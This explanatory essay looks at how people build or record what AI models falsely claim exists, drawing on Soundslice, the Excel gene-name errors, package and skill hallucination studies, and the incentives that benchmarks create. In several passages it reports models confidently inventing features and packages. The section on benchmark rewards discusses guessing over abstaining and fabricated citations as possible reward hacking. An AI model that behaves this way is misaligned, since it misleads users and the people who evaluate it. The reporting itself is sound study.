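# When people change the world to match AI mistakes

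## What it means to adopt a model's error

In 2025 the sheet-music website Soundslice added a tool for importing plain-text guitar tablature because ChatGPT had been sending people to the site to use such a tool when none existed. The founder, Adrian Holovaty, described this in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (2025) and knew of no earlier case.

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. Language models make false statements, such as describing product features, software packages, court decisions and papers that do not exist. People usually correct or ignore these statements, but sometimes they build the missing thing or write the false claim into a record that others trust. The error then outlasts the conversation. This has happened in software, courts and scholarship.

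### Hallucination, ground truth and adoption

A hallucination is a model's fluent, confident statement that is false or refers to something that does not exist. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call these "plausible falsehoods" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In one example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

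They also mention a common rival definition, which counts any output without grounds in the training data or the user's prompt as a hallucination. For most purposes the choice of definition hardly matters, but it does in a case like Soundslice. If nothing in the training data supported the claim about tablature, the claim was a hallucination under the rival definition and will remain one. Under the falsehood definition, the same claim was a hallucination before Soundslice released its tool and a correct answer afterwards. The falsehood definition is more useful for this subject because it allows for a false statement becoming true.

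Ground truth means the facts or labels against which people score a model's output in training, testing or monitoring. Supervised training compares a model's predictions with the correct answers and adjusts the model based on the difference. TDWI's *What Is Ground Truth?* (2026) defines those correct answers as the ground truth and warns that they are harder to obtain and trust than the definition suggests. The glossary of *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms* lists their sources as human labelling, sensor data and, in some cases, simulation. In human labelling, for example, a person looks at a photograph of a cat and types "cat". The term "ground truth" therefore covers both the fact and the label someone recorded for it, and the distinction matters only when the two disagree.

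People adopt a model's error when they make a false output true, or treat it as true, instead of correcting it. An error is *made true* when somebody creates the invented thing, so the statement is correct from then on. It is *recorded as true* when the statement stays false but enters a judgment, a database or a reference list that others rely on.

### Four outcomes of one false statement

Suppose a chatbot tells people in a small town that the public library is open on Sundays. The library is closed on Sundays, and its website gives the right hours. Four things can happen next.

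| Outcome | What people do | The statement | The world | The record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | A resident checks the website before setting out and reports the mistake | False | Closed on Sundays | Right |
| Acted on without lasting change | A family drives to the library, finds the doors locked and goes home | False | Closed on Sundays, and one wasted trip | Right |
| Made true | So many people turn up that the librarian starts opening on Sundays | False at first, true from the first open Sunday | Open on Sundays | Right, once the librarian updates the website |
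| Recorded as true | An editor copies the Sunday hours from the chatbot into the town directory | False | Closed on Sundays | Wrong in the directory, by which other people plan their visits |

Some notation makes the difference between the last two rows exact. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a formal definition by Xu and colleagues (2024), who treat hallucination as inconsistency between a computable model and a computable ground-truth function. If h(x) is the model's answer to a question x and f(x) is the true answer, the model hallucinates on x when h(x) ≠ f(x).

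The library example needs two additions to this notation. Facts change, so f(x) needs a date. People also mostly look facts up rather than check in person, so we need a third quantity, r(x), for the answer in whatever record they consult. At the start, the chatbot's answer h(x) is "open", while the true answer f(x) and the recorded answer r(x) are both "closed". A developer who repairs the model changes h(x) to match f(x). The librarian who gives in to the crowd changes f(x) to match h(x), and r(x) changes too once the website is updated. The directory editor changes r(x) to match h(x) but leaves f(x) unchanged, so someone who later tests the chatbot against the directory will find perfect agreement even though the library is still closed.

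People can make a model's false claim true only if it concerns something they still have the power to change. A librarian can open the library on Sundays, and a programmer can write a missing feature. False claims about the past can enter the record, but people can't make them true. For example, nobody can now arrange for a court to have decided a case in 1998, or for Kalai to have been born on July 3, one of the birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for him.

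The two forms of adoption can also happen one after the other. Because of the false entry in the directory, people may arrive at locked doors every week until the librarian opens them. The entry then becomes a small self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that causes itself to become true.

### The genes that Excel turned into dates

People were changing things to fit a program's mistakes before language models came into use. Geneticists did so internationally, and they carefully measured the mistake before and after the change.

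The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC) assigns each human gene a symbol, a short code of letters and numbers. Some older symbols looked like dates, such as *SEPT2*, for Septin 2, and *MARCH1*, for a gene whose full name begins "Membrane-Associated Ring Finger". When researchers entered these two in a Microsoft Excel spreadsheet, the program by default changed them to "2-Sep" and "1-Mar". Researchers first described the problem in 2004, according to *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016).

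Excel gave no warning when it converted gene names to dates. A user who noticed a date in the gene column and tried to fix it by switching the column's format to "text" or "number" would get a five-digit number instead of the gene name, because Excel stores a date as the number of days since the start of 1900. Saving the file made the loss permanent.

Geneticists publish such lists as supplementary files with their papers, and other geneticists download and reuse them. Ziemann and his co-workers wrote scripts to screen the Excel files that accompanied articles in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015, then opened every suspect file by hand. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) contained at least one converted name. The number of affected papers had been growing by about 15% a year, compared with 3.8% for published papers overall. In the Gene Expression Omnibus, a public repository of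 gene data, 39.7% of files were affected. Each of these errors put a date where a gene belonged, in a file that other people trusted, so it was recorded as true. In 166 of the 987 damaged files, nothing else identified the gene.

The 2016 paper attracted much attention, and some of the same researchers expected the errors to decline as a result. To check, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, screened 166,139 genomics articles from 2014 to 2020. They found converted names in 3,436 of the 11,117 that had Excel gene lists, or 30.9%. The higher figure does not by itself mean that the problem had got worse, because the second screen covered far more journals and its software also recognised the five-digit numbers that the first had missed. Within the second screen, the yearly rate stayed between 28.1% and 32.9%, with no fall after 2016 despite the publicity and the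 twelve years of warnings before it.

The HGNC had also begun with warnings. In its *Summer newsletter 2020* (2020), the committee said it had tried to publicise how to change Excel's settings, until it realised it "could not possibly reach everybody" who used Excel for gene lists. A project on genetics in medicine then alerted it to the scale of the problem in clinics. The committee consulted researchers who had published on the genes, with what it called "mixed results", and after several rounds of consultation it changed the symbols during 2019. The prefix MARCH became MARCHF, MARC became MTARC and SEPT became SEPTIN, while *DEC1* became *DELEC1*. *The importance of being the HGNC* (Bruford, Braschi and colleagues, 2022) puts the total at 27 genes.

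This became widely known in August 2020, when the committee published new naming rules. In *Guidelines for Human Gene Nomenclature*, Bruford, Braschi and colleagues included "symbols that affect data handling and retrieval" among the things that may justify a change, and gave the Excel dates as the example. Elspeth Bruford, the committee's coordinator, told The Verge that the committee had never before rewritten its guidelines specifically to counter a problem caused by software.

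The committee did not rename the genes lightly. The same guidelines made stable symbols a priority, and Tweedie, Braschi and colleagues (2020), in *Genenames.org*, warned that changing a disease gene's symbol can cause confusion and could even lead to a wrong diagnosis and treatment. The committee still changed the symbols, even though the fault was in Excel.

Fixing the software would have posed little technical difficulty. When Abeysooriya and colleagues tested four spreadsheet programs, Excel and Google Sheets turned gene names into dates however the names were entered, while LibreOffice and Gnumeric left them alone. Bruford's theory is that Microsoft had little commercial reason to change a feature that its other customers used very widely. She told The Verge that gene lists are "quite a limited use case" for Excel. Microsoft did not respond to the outlet's request for comment.

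Changing users' habits was even harder. They could prevent the conversion by formatting the cells as text before pasting, but every user had to know this and remember to do it for every file. Many were handling tens of thousands of genes and didn't know that anything had changed. Even a repaired file could go wrong again when a colleague opened it without the right formatting.

By contrast, one committee, the HGNC, was in charge of the names, and only 27 needed changing. Large databases such as Ensembl and UniProt display the HGNC's symbols, so a change made once spreads widely. As a doctor who uses its database explained to CAP Today, the committee can't force anyone to comply, and it relies on journal editors, reviewers and professional societies to enforce its recommendations. Even so, it was far better placed to act than the scattered users of a spreadsheet.

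Microsoft eventually provided a remedy in October 2023, when it made a setting broadly available in Excel that stops the program from converting strings of letters and numbers to dates. *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*, the announcement by product manager Chirag Fifadra, describes an option that users have to select themselves, so the setting doesn't protect researchers who have never heard of the problem.

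The new names did not end the errors. Old files keep the old symbols, and other species also have genes with date-like names. Abeysooriya and colleagues found 1,544 vulnerable gene names across 104 groups of organisms. *Gene Updater*, a paper on a repair tool, cites monitoring from 2022 that still found roughly 50 to 100 affected articles a month. *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*, a guide for researchers who reuse gene data, still describes corrupted symbols as "unfortunately common" in the Gene Expression Omnibus.

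The parallel with language models is imperfect. The committee removed the inputs that triggered Excel's error rather than making its output true, which is a bit like renaming the library so that the chatbot stops confusing it with another one. Excel also followed a fixed rule, whereas a language model composes a new answer each time. But language models create the same kind of pressure that led a scientific community to change its own vocabulary because it could not get a program changed.

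Part of that pressure came from repetition. Excel made the same conversion every time, so a committee could plan around it, which would not have been possible with DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays. The number of people affected also mattered, since a single researcher with one spoiled file would have just repaired it. It also mattered that geneticists lost the data, while Microsoft was the company that could have stopped the error at its source. Soundslice was in much the same position with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as Holovaty's, remarked that building the feature was easier than convincing OpenAI to patch the chatbot.

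### What the known cases can support

These conditions come from cases in which people did change something. Nobody has compared those cases with errors that also recurred, reached many people and cost the wrong party money, but that everyone kept ignoring. The conditions therefore describe reasonably well how adoption tends to start, but they are a poor basis for predicting which errors people will adopt.

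The known cases are also a selected sample, and no census of adopted errors exists. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of things that have gone wrong with AI, lists Soundslice under the title *ChatGPT Reportedly Misleads Users About Soundslice Features, Allegedly Prompting Unplanned Product Development* (2025). The entry's only source is Holovaty's own post about building the importer. A company that did the same thing without writing about it is missing from the evidence, as is one that turned such misdirected customers away.

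Ziemann and his colleagues could count gene errors because the files were public and the errors were visible as dates in columns of genes. Once somebody has made an error true, anyone who checks the statement will find it correct, and would have to trace its history to learn that it began as an invention. Errors that were only recorded as true are easier to find, at least in principle, because a searcher can look for the cited case or paper and fail to find it. Any tally of known cases will therefore tend to undercount the errors that people made true, and it cannot show what share of all false outputs people go on to adopt.

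## Why models repeat the same false statement

Unlike Excel, a language model could make a different error for each person. Whether people adapt to its errors therefore depends on how many of them repeat the same false statement.

A chatbot's hallucination rate is a poor guide to whether people will adopt its inventions unless one also knows how often it repeats the same one. In a hypothetical example, programmers ask a chatbot 100,000 questions that call for a software package, and 1% of its answers name a package that does not exist. If each of those 1,000 errors gives a different name, each imaginary package gets one request, and nobody who could write it sees any demand. If 78% of the errors give the same name, 780 people look for the same package. A chatbot ten times as accurate would make only 100 errors, but with the same concentration it would still send 78 people looking for one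 package.

### How a model arrives at an invention

Developers train a language model in two stages. During pretraining the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and during post-training developers adjust it towards the answers people want. Kalai and colleagues find causes of hallucination in both stages.

Their argument about pretraining compares producing statements with judging them. Take all the plausible statements a model might produce and divide them into a valid set V and an erroneous set E. Then use the model as a judge. Mix valid statements half and half with random errors, and count the model as accepting a statement whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err is the probability that the model produces a false statement, and err_iiv is the share of the mixture that it misjudges, then

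err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are far more wrong answers than right ones. A birthday, for example, has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The term δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of its training text, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. A model that often misjudges whether statements are true will therefore also produce false ones, even if its training text contained no mistakes.

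Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by memorising them. The paper's simpler bound for these facts is that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), points out that spelling and grammar recur constantly and that models seldom get them wrong.

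Package names are partly predictable and partly arbitrary. Programmers form them by conventions that a model can learn from thousands of examples, but whether anyone has registered a particular name is an arbitrary fact. A model can therefore easily produce a name that follows every convention but belongs to no package. In *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* (Communications of the ACM), security researcher Joseph Spracklen described one way this happens. A model writes a name in fragments called tokens, and it can choose early tokens that no real package name begins with. However it then finishes the name, the result won't match a real package.

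Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, found that 8.7% of the Python package names their models invented belonged to real JavaScript packages. Few of the invented names were simple misspellings. Only 13.4% were within two character changes of a real Python package, while 48.6% were at least six changes away. Just 0.17% were packages that had once existed and since disappeared, although the researchers had expected to find many.

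This mixture probably explains why some errors vary and others repeat. Language conventions don't make one unknown birthday more likely than another, and DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, they got three unrelated answers, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A naming convention allows far fewer plausible answers, and a wrong name that fits it well may be the model's most likely answer. Spracklen and colleagues found some evidence of this when they made models discard their less probable tokens. This should have reduced the number of invented packages if they came from randomly picking improbable tokens, but the number rose slightly.

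### The reward for guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the benchmarks developers use to compare models discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

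The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. To make a model answer only when it is more than 75% sure, a test could give one point for a right answer, zero for not answering, and take off three for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − 3(1 − p), which is above zero only when p exceeds 0.75.

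One reply, Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, accepts Kalai and colleagues' explanation but doubts that any company would adopt their solution. It predicts that users would abandon a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to even 30% of questions, and adds that estimating confidence takes extra computing, which is hard to justify in a cheap consumer product. Its evidence about users is limited to an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people paid less attention to displays that flagged uncertain readings. The essay also calls hallucinations mathematically inevitable. Kalai and colleagues deny this, because their bound on errors applies to models fresh from pretraining and a finished model can always abstain.

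Whether rewards cause the fabrications is harder to establish. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open models at different stages of training 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in the others, which fits the incentive account. However, Naboulsi had predicted before collecting data that post-training would raise fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, and this did not happen. A model that simply follows the instruction to supply citations could produce the same results, so Naboulsi's verdict on rewards as the cause is "possibly, but not proven".

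### Running the same prompt ten times

Measuring repetition takes a different experiment. Spracklen and his colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript. The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. The commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and the open-source models invented 21.7%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the follow-up test is still useful.

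Spracklen and colleagues randomly picked 500 prompts that had led a model to invent a software package, and ran each one ten more times on four of the models. The same invented name came back all ten times in 43% of cases, never in 39%, and in some of the runs in the remaining 18%.

More recent evidence comes from agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. An agent can download "skills", each a small bundle of instructions for one job, and users often ask the agent which skill they need. In *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026), Yuan, Guo and colleagues sent 15,000 such requests to four language models on their own and eight agents. They took 5,000 requests from developer forums and built the other 10,000 from descriptions of real skills, so that each of these had a right answer. They counted a skill name as invented only if they found it neither in the skill registries nor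 on GitHub, the main public store of code.

Every configuration produced names of skills that don't exist. The share of distinct names that were false ranged from 6.5% to 62.0% and averaged 43.1% on forum questions. Most of the models had finished training before the skills format appeared in December 2025, which partly explains the high rates. These models had web search, but it helped little, because a search for *file-system-operations* returns many pages without showing whether a skill has that name.

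The team then ran 500 of the prompts ten times each on seven configurations and counted how often the most common invented name appeared. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average was 7.8 times in ten. When asked for a skill whose real name was *citation-chasing-mapping*, it answered *citation-compass* in all ten runs.

Much as in the package study, the 78% average combines names that appeared in every run with names that appeared less often. Of the invented names, 53% appeared in all ten runs, so the other 47% must have appeared in about five on average. If every name had had a 78% chance of appearing in each run, only about 8% would have appeared in all ten (0.78^10 ≈ 0.083). Open-weight models, which anyone can download, produced their most common invented name only 1.5 to 2.0 times, close to the defined minimum of one.

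These numbers overstate the repetition a software maker or registry would see, because real users do not all type the same prompt. Small changes to a model's settings can also alter the name. When Yuan's team varied the randomness setting of GLM-4.5, the model answered the same request with *retellai-troubleshooting*, *retellai-troubleshooter*, *fix-retell-ai* and *retellai-debug*, and never the real name. Someone hoping to register the invented skill would face four different names, but a company deciding what to build would see four requests for the same thing. Models can therefore create visible demand for an invented feature even when its wording varies.

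### Most inventions belong to one model

Different models mostly invent different names. In the package study, 81% of the distinct false names each came from only one model, even though several of the models belonged to the same families. Similarly, 92.8% of the invented skills each came from only one configuration.

That left 410 skill names that at least two configurations had invented. Six models independently invented *classification-model-builder*. The same overlap occurs with package names. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) found 104 names that all five of the newer models tested had invented, and suggests this happens because the models share training text and apply naming rules too broadly.

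Yuan and colleagues argue that the shared names are disproportionately important because they make up 7.2% of the invented names but 15.3% of the recommendations. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the totals work out to almost exactly one recommendation per name per configuration, so a name shared by two configurations is automatically counted twice. The paper's counts also conflict, since its figures for the separate configurations add up to about 18,300 invented names, far more than 5,669 distinct names could produce if only 7.2% were shared. Their exact share is therefore uncertain, although the existence of shared names is well supported.

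Models can also fail on the same questions without inventing the same answer. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on 270 impossible coding requests, and for 33 of them, at least 16 models failed. The requests that caused the most failures mentioned a plausible package that did not exist. In these cases, the user supplies the false name and the model treats it as real.

However, people can adopt an error that only one model makes. A popular chatbot that keeps repeating the error can send enough people to the same place to prompt a change, as ChatGPT did with Soundslice. But an error confined to one model is more likely to disappear when the developer replaces that model, which gives people less time to respond to it.

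### What retrieval can fix

If a model invents names because it has not memorised the registry, one defence is to show it real entries from the registry. Yuan and colleagues tried this with four open-weight models and 2,000 prompts. For each request, they used a program to find the ten real skills whose descriptions were most similar to the request, and instructed the model to recommend only from that list. The average share of invented names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%.

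| Model | Invented names, without retrieval | Invented names, with retrieval | Right skill named, without retrieval | Right skill named, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 8B | 61.3% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 12.9% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 46.4% | 10.0% | 2.2% | 15.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 16.5% | 10.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 30B | 22.8% | 0.6% | 20.7% | 16.0% |

With retrieval, the best model named the right skill only about one time in six, and the two models that had done best without retrieval got worse. Retrieval mostly replaced invented names with real but wrong ones, or with no recommendation. A user who gets the wrong skill still has a problem, but nobody receives a request for a skill that does not exist.

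Retrieval had helped less in tests by Spracklen's team, perhaps because the team supplied real package names as extra information and did not forbid others. It cut one model's rate of invented package names from 16.1% to 12.2% and another's from 26.3% to 13.4%. Retraining the first model on its valid answers cut its rate to 2.7%, but also lowered its score on a standard programming test from 51.4% to 25.3%.

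Asking models to check themselves worked poorly for skills. When Yuan's team told the models to remove any name they could not verify, the rate fell only to 33.2%, and most of that drop occurred because the models stopped recommending anything. In a separate test, models distinguished real skills from ones they had invented with 51% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, compared with 50% for guessing. Three of the four models in the older package study scored above 75% on a similar task, possibly because their training text contained many real packages, while the newer models had seen hardly any skills.

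Other defences reject answers that differ between attempts or between models. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the answers conflicted. This reduced the number of wrong answers but also lost some correct ones. Yuan's team accepted a skill name only if two models produced it, which removed 92.8% of the invented names and more than half of the real ones. Both methods work best on scattered errors, which people were unlikely to adopt anyway. A model that answers *citation-compass* ten times out of ten would pass the first test, and *classification-model-builder* would pass the second if both models were among the six that invented it.

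## Software makers who build what a model invented

When a model tells many people about the same invented software feature, a lot of them contact the company that makes the software. The company can put up with them, correct them or build the feature. Soundslice built one such feature, and Adrian Holovaty wrote about how that happened.

### The Soundslice importer

Soundslice has a scanner that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play back and edit. Holovaty checks its error logs to see which images scan badly. Over a few months in 2025, he found screenshots of ChatGPT conversations among the photographs. They contained ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music in ordinary typed characters. The scanner could not read it, and according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*, Soundslice had never advertised that it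 could.

Holovaty was mystified for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself. It produced some tablature, with instructions to enter it into Soundslice. Other people had received the same instructions to create an account, import the tablature and listen to it. New users therefore had false expectations of the product, and Soundslice looked bad when the import failed.

PC Gamer quotes Holovaty as telling 404 Media that the scanner received "around 5-10" of these images a day for a month or two, or roughly 150 to 600 in all. This is only a rough guide to the number of people, because one user may have uploaded several images, while others may have looked for the import button and left without uploading anything.

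Holovaty thought Soundslice could ignore the problem and go on frustrating people, put up banners telling ChatGPT users that the feature did not exist, or spend a few hours writing it. He thought the banners would be "disproportional and lame". The company wrote an importer for ASCII tablature, which had been near the bottom of the list of software he expected to write that year, and changed the text in the scanner to point people to it.

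Holovaty was happy to add a tool that helps people, but felt that Soundslice had been pushed into it. He asked whether anyone should develop features in response to misinformation.

The invented feature was easy to build because Soundslice already played music from notation and only needed to accept one more format. The company could also trace the idea through its logs, because users had uploaded the conversations that misled them. A company whose customers only typed a request into a search box might never have found the source.

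### Functions and commands that models guess

Programmers face a smaller version of the same problem. An application programming interface, or API, is the set of commands through which one program uses another. Each command has an exact name, and a call to a name that does not exist fails. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) lists *library misuse* as one type of error and gives the example of `np.linear_regression`, a function that the numerical library NumPy does not have.

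Instant, a database service for people who build apps, had a command called `tx.update` that changed a record if it existed and created it if it didn't. Instant's *Writing data* calls this "upsert" mode, from "update" and "insert". Models kept trying to create records with `tx.create`, a command Instant didn't have. This was a sensible guess, since most databases have separate commands for creating and changing records.

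Instant seems to have tried correcting the models first. An earlier version of its instructions for language models told them to use `update`, not `create`. Niki, a programmer at the company, writes in *Gaslight-driven development* that the models kept writing `create`, so Instant added it. `update` still creates records too, but `create` is slightly stricter because it gives an error if the record already exists. Instant's home page lists create, update and delete as the three basic operations, but its sample code for a new to-do item still uses `update`. Instant is closing down, and its services will run until August 31, 2027.

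Steve Yegge, a veteran software engineer, went much further with Beads, a task tracker for coding agents. An agent tends to lose its plans when a session ends, so Beads stores each task in a database with links to the tasks it depends on. Agents operate it by typing commands such as `bd close`, where `bd` is the program and `close` is a subcommand. Yegge watched what agents tried to type and then made it work. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he says that he "made their hallucinations real, over and over", until nearly every guess was correct. After four months Beads had more than 100 subcommands, many with further subcommands, alternative spellings and aliases (second names for the same thing). Individual changes could be small. One line in the release notes for version 0.58, for example, adds `--comment` as an alias in `bd close` and `--yes` as an alias in another command.

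Yegge calls the method "desire paths", after the tracks people wear across grass where there is no pavement. A small open-source program, also named desire-path, automates much of it for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It records every failed tool call, ranks the failures by frequency and looks for real tools with similarly spelled names. If the agent keeps calling `read_file` when the tool is named `Read`, the user can run one command to redirect all later calls to `Read`, without any change by the tool's maker.

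Some programmers look for these errors on purpose. In a Hacker News discussion of Holovaty's post, a user called kragen described making GPT-4 guess how an API worked instead of explaining the API to it. Sometimes the guess was better than the existing design, and kragen changed the API so that the model's code would run. Kragen added that the method can reveal that an interface is unintuitive, but not that it is slow or unreliable, and that it doesn't work on very popular APIs, presumably because the model already knows them.

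### Making guesses come out right in advance

By 2026 larger companies were redesigning their tools so that agents would guess wrong less often. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2026) has more than 100 products and nearly 3,000 API operations, and its teams had given similar commands different names. If an agent learned from one product that `info` displays a resource, it would try `info` on another product where the command was `get`, and the call would fail. Reviewers could not catch every inconsistency by hand, so Cloudflare wrote naming rules into the system that generates its commands. The command for displaying a resource is now always `get`, and the option for skipping a confirmation is always `--force`.

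Pulumi's *Better CLI Interactions for Agents and Humans* describes a similar reorganisation of a tool for managing cloud servers. The company wanted people and agents to be able to guess the right command, so it settled on a short list of verbs, such as `list`, `get`, `new` and `edit`, and replaced product names with ordinary nouns. A user now creates an environment by typing `pulumi env new`. The old command, `esc init`, used the product's name and still works as an alias.

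Cloudflare and Pulumi were responding to agents' guesses in general, so neither had to build every command an agent invented. When Cloudflare chose `get` over `info`, it made some likely guesses right and left others wrong, but the wrong ones became easier to predict. Yegge's approach accepts both words, which leaves more commands to document and keep working.

A software maker can safely turn a wrong name for a harmless command into an alias, but a tool that accepted every invented file path would be dangerous. In *Rewrite your CLI for AI agents*, Poehnelt gives the example of an agent that invents the path `../../.ssh`, which leads out of the folder it is working in and towards the folder where many computers keep their login keys. Poehnelt's tool confines all output to the current folder and rejects malformed identifiers.

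### The phone lookup that OpenCage could not build

The German company OpenCage had the same trouble two years before Soundslice. It sells a geocoding API, which converts place names to map coordinates and back. ChatGPT was telling people that the API could also locate a mobile phone from its number, and OpenCage publicly denied it.

The false belief was older than ChatGPT. In April 2022, OpenCage (2022) wrote that YouTube tutorials were teaching people to locate any phone with a short Python script. The script looked up the country for the phone's dialling code ("India" for +91) and sent that name to OpenCage's API, which correctly returned a point near the middle of the country. People then complained that the phone was somewhere else.

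Early in 2023, new customers began to answer "ChatGPT" when OpenCage asked how they had heard of the company. Over eight weeks, their numbers grew from a few to a steady flow. Many made a handful of requests on the free trial and then stopped, which was unusual. When the company wrote to some of them, it learned that "it didn't work". ChatGPT had been recommending OpenCage for phone lookups and supplying Python code to copy. Support requests were coming in every day. The company blamed the old tutorials, which it assumed ChatGPT had picked up in training. It said the tutorials alone had brought only a handful of frustrated sign-ups, and estimated that the problem was now several orders of magnitude bigger.

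OpenCage, unlike Soundslice later, could not build what the model had invented. Finding a phone requires an application on the phone, with its owner's permission to read the location, and a geocoding company has no such access. The Decoder's *Company wins customers via ChatGPT* quotes OpenCage's co-founder Ed Freyfogle, who wrote in a post that the company had never offered the service, had no plans to and was not technically able to. The post gave the support team a page to send people to. In it, Freyfogle also admitted that the company had no clear way to solve the problem and asked readers for suggestions.

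Such a notice reaches people only after they have signed up and failed, and it may do little to change what the chatbot tells the next person. OpenCage later released a server that lets language models call its real geocoding service through the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside data. This helps connected models use the service properly, but someone who asks an unconnected chatbot how to trace a phone could still get the old answer. OpenCage's two posts contain no monthly counts of mistaken sign-ups, so they don't show whether the denials reduced those sign-ups.

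Makers of programming tools have a better way to correct a model, because they can often give it instructions. Instant supplies rules files that developers save in their projects, where coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex read them. Soundslice and OpenCage had no comparable way to add instructions to a stranger's ChatGPT conversation. Instant still ended up adding `create`, even though it had the rules files.

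### Comparing the costs

A software maker can compare the costs of ignoring a model's error, correcting it, and building what the model invented. If the error misinforms n users per month, each costs the company an average of c in support time and lost goodwill, and the error lasts T months, then ignoring it costs n × c × T.

A notice costs K to write and removes a share s of the harm, so the total cost is K + (1 − s) × n × c × T. Building the feature costs B at the start and m per month in upkeep, or B + m × U over the company's planning period of U months. This assumes the feature fully satisfies the people who come for it.

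Suppose each misinformed user costs $3. A notice costs $200 and halves the harm. The feature costs $2,000 to build and $100 a month to maintain, and the company is planning for one year.

| Misinformed users | Ignore | Post a notice | Build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 a month for 12 months | $1,800 | $1,100 | $3,200 |
| 200 a month for 12 months | $7,200 | $3,800 | $3,200 |
| 200 a month for 3 months | $1,800 | $1,100 | $3,200 |

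With these numbers, building the feature costs less than a notice once more than 2,000 misinformed people arrive during the year. At 200 a month, the total reaches 2,000 after ten months. But if the chatbot's developer releases a new model after three months and the error disappears, the software company has paid for a feature to meet demand that no longer exists. It also has to keep maintaining the feature, because some customers will have started using it.

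If building the feature costs only $500, perhaps a few hours of a programmer's time, the break-even point falls to 1,000 people. At Soundslice's rate of 150 to 300 images a month, counting each image as one person, reaching that number would take three to seven months. The case for building was probably stronger than this, since the calculation leaves out the feature's value to customers whom no chatbot misled, and some of the misinformed users may stay and pay. For OpenCage, B was effectively infinite, so no number of disappointed users could have justified building the feature.

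The tradeoff changes again when the user is an agent. A failed command does little harm, because the agent usually reads the error message and tries something else, but agents may repeat the failure thousands of times. An alias can take a single line of code, so adding one for any given guess nearly always looks worthwhile. Beads has more than 100 subcommands because Yegge made that decision over and over. Judging each alias separately leaves out the drawbacks of having so many.

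The company also has to know how many people come to it because of the model's false claim, which few companies can measure. Holovaty could count uploads, and OpenCage asked new customers where they had heard of it. The company may not have a choice if the false promise came from a support chatbot on its own website. A tribunal may order the company to honour the promise, as one did with Air Canada in 2024.

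### Evidence and opinion

Niki's main argument for building what a model invents is that the model was trained on a vast number of other APIs, so its guess is the one most developers would make first. Developers who guess wrong usually blame themselves, read the documentation and fix their code, and the maker never hears about it. With a model, the maker can observe a newcomer's mistake at any time. This argument is plausible and fits the finding that many invented package names follow common naming conventions. However, neither Niki nor the companies redesigning their commands report comparing models' guesses with those of human beginners. A simple test would be to give both groups the same half-described interface and see how often they choose the same names.

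Guesses can agree and still be wrong. Course slides from UT Austin describe six versions of one component, built from a deliberately vague specification. The component lets a request through if a limited balance covers the amount to deduct for it. The specification did not cover negative amounts. Five of the six versions accepted them, and four of those let the balance rise above its permitted maximum. When a request required more than the balance could ever hold, five versions returned a message to try again later, although the request could never succeed. Six versions are a small sample, but they show why it is safer to use a common guess for a command's name than for its behavior. A maker who adopts the familiar name `create` still has to decide what the command does when the record already exists.

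The results probably help users, but the benefit is mostly unmeasured. Soundslice's customers benefit from being able to import tablature, though Holovaty's post gives no figures for how many do. Yegge says that nearly every guess by an agent now succeeds, but he gives no success rate from before or after his changes. The agents also improved while he was working. In an interview with Software Engineering Daily, he credited Claude Opus 4.5 with making his next project, Gas Town, possible. Mistral's *Spaces*, about another command-line tool, says that changes made for agents did not make the tool worse for people, but that is the maker's own judgement.

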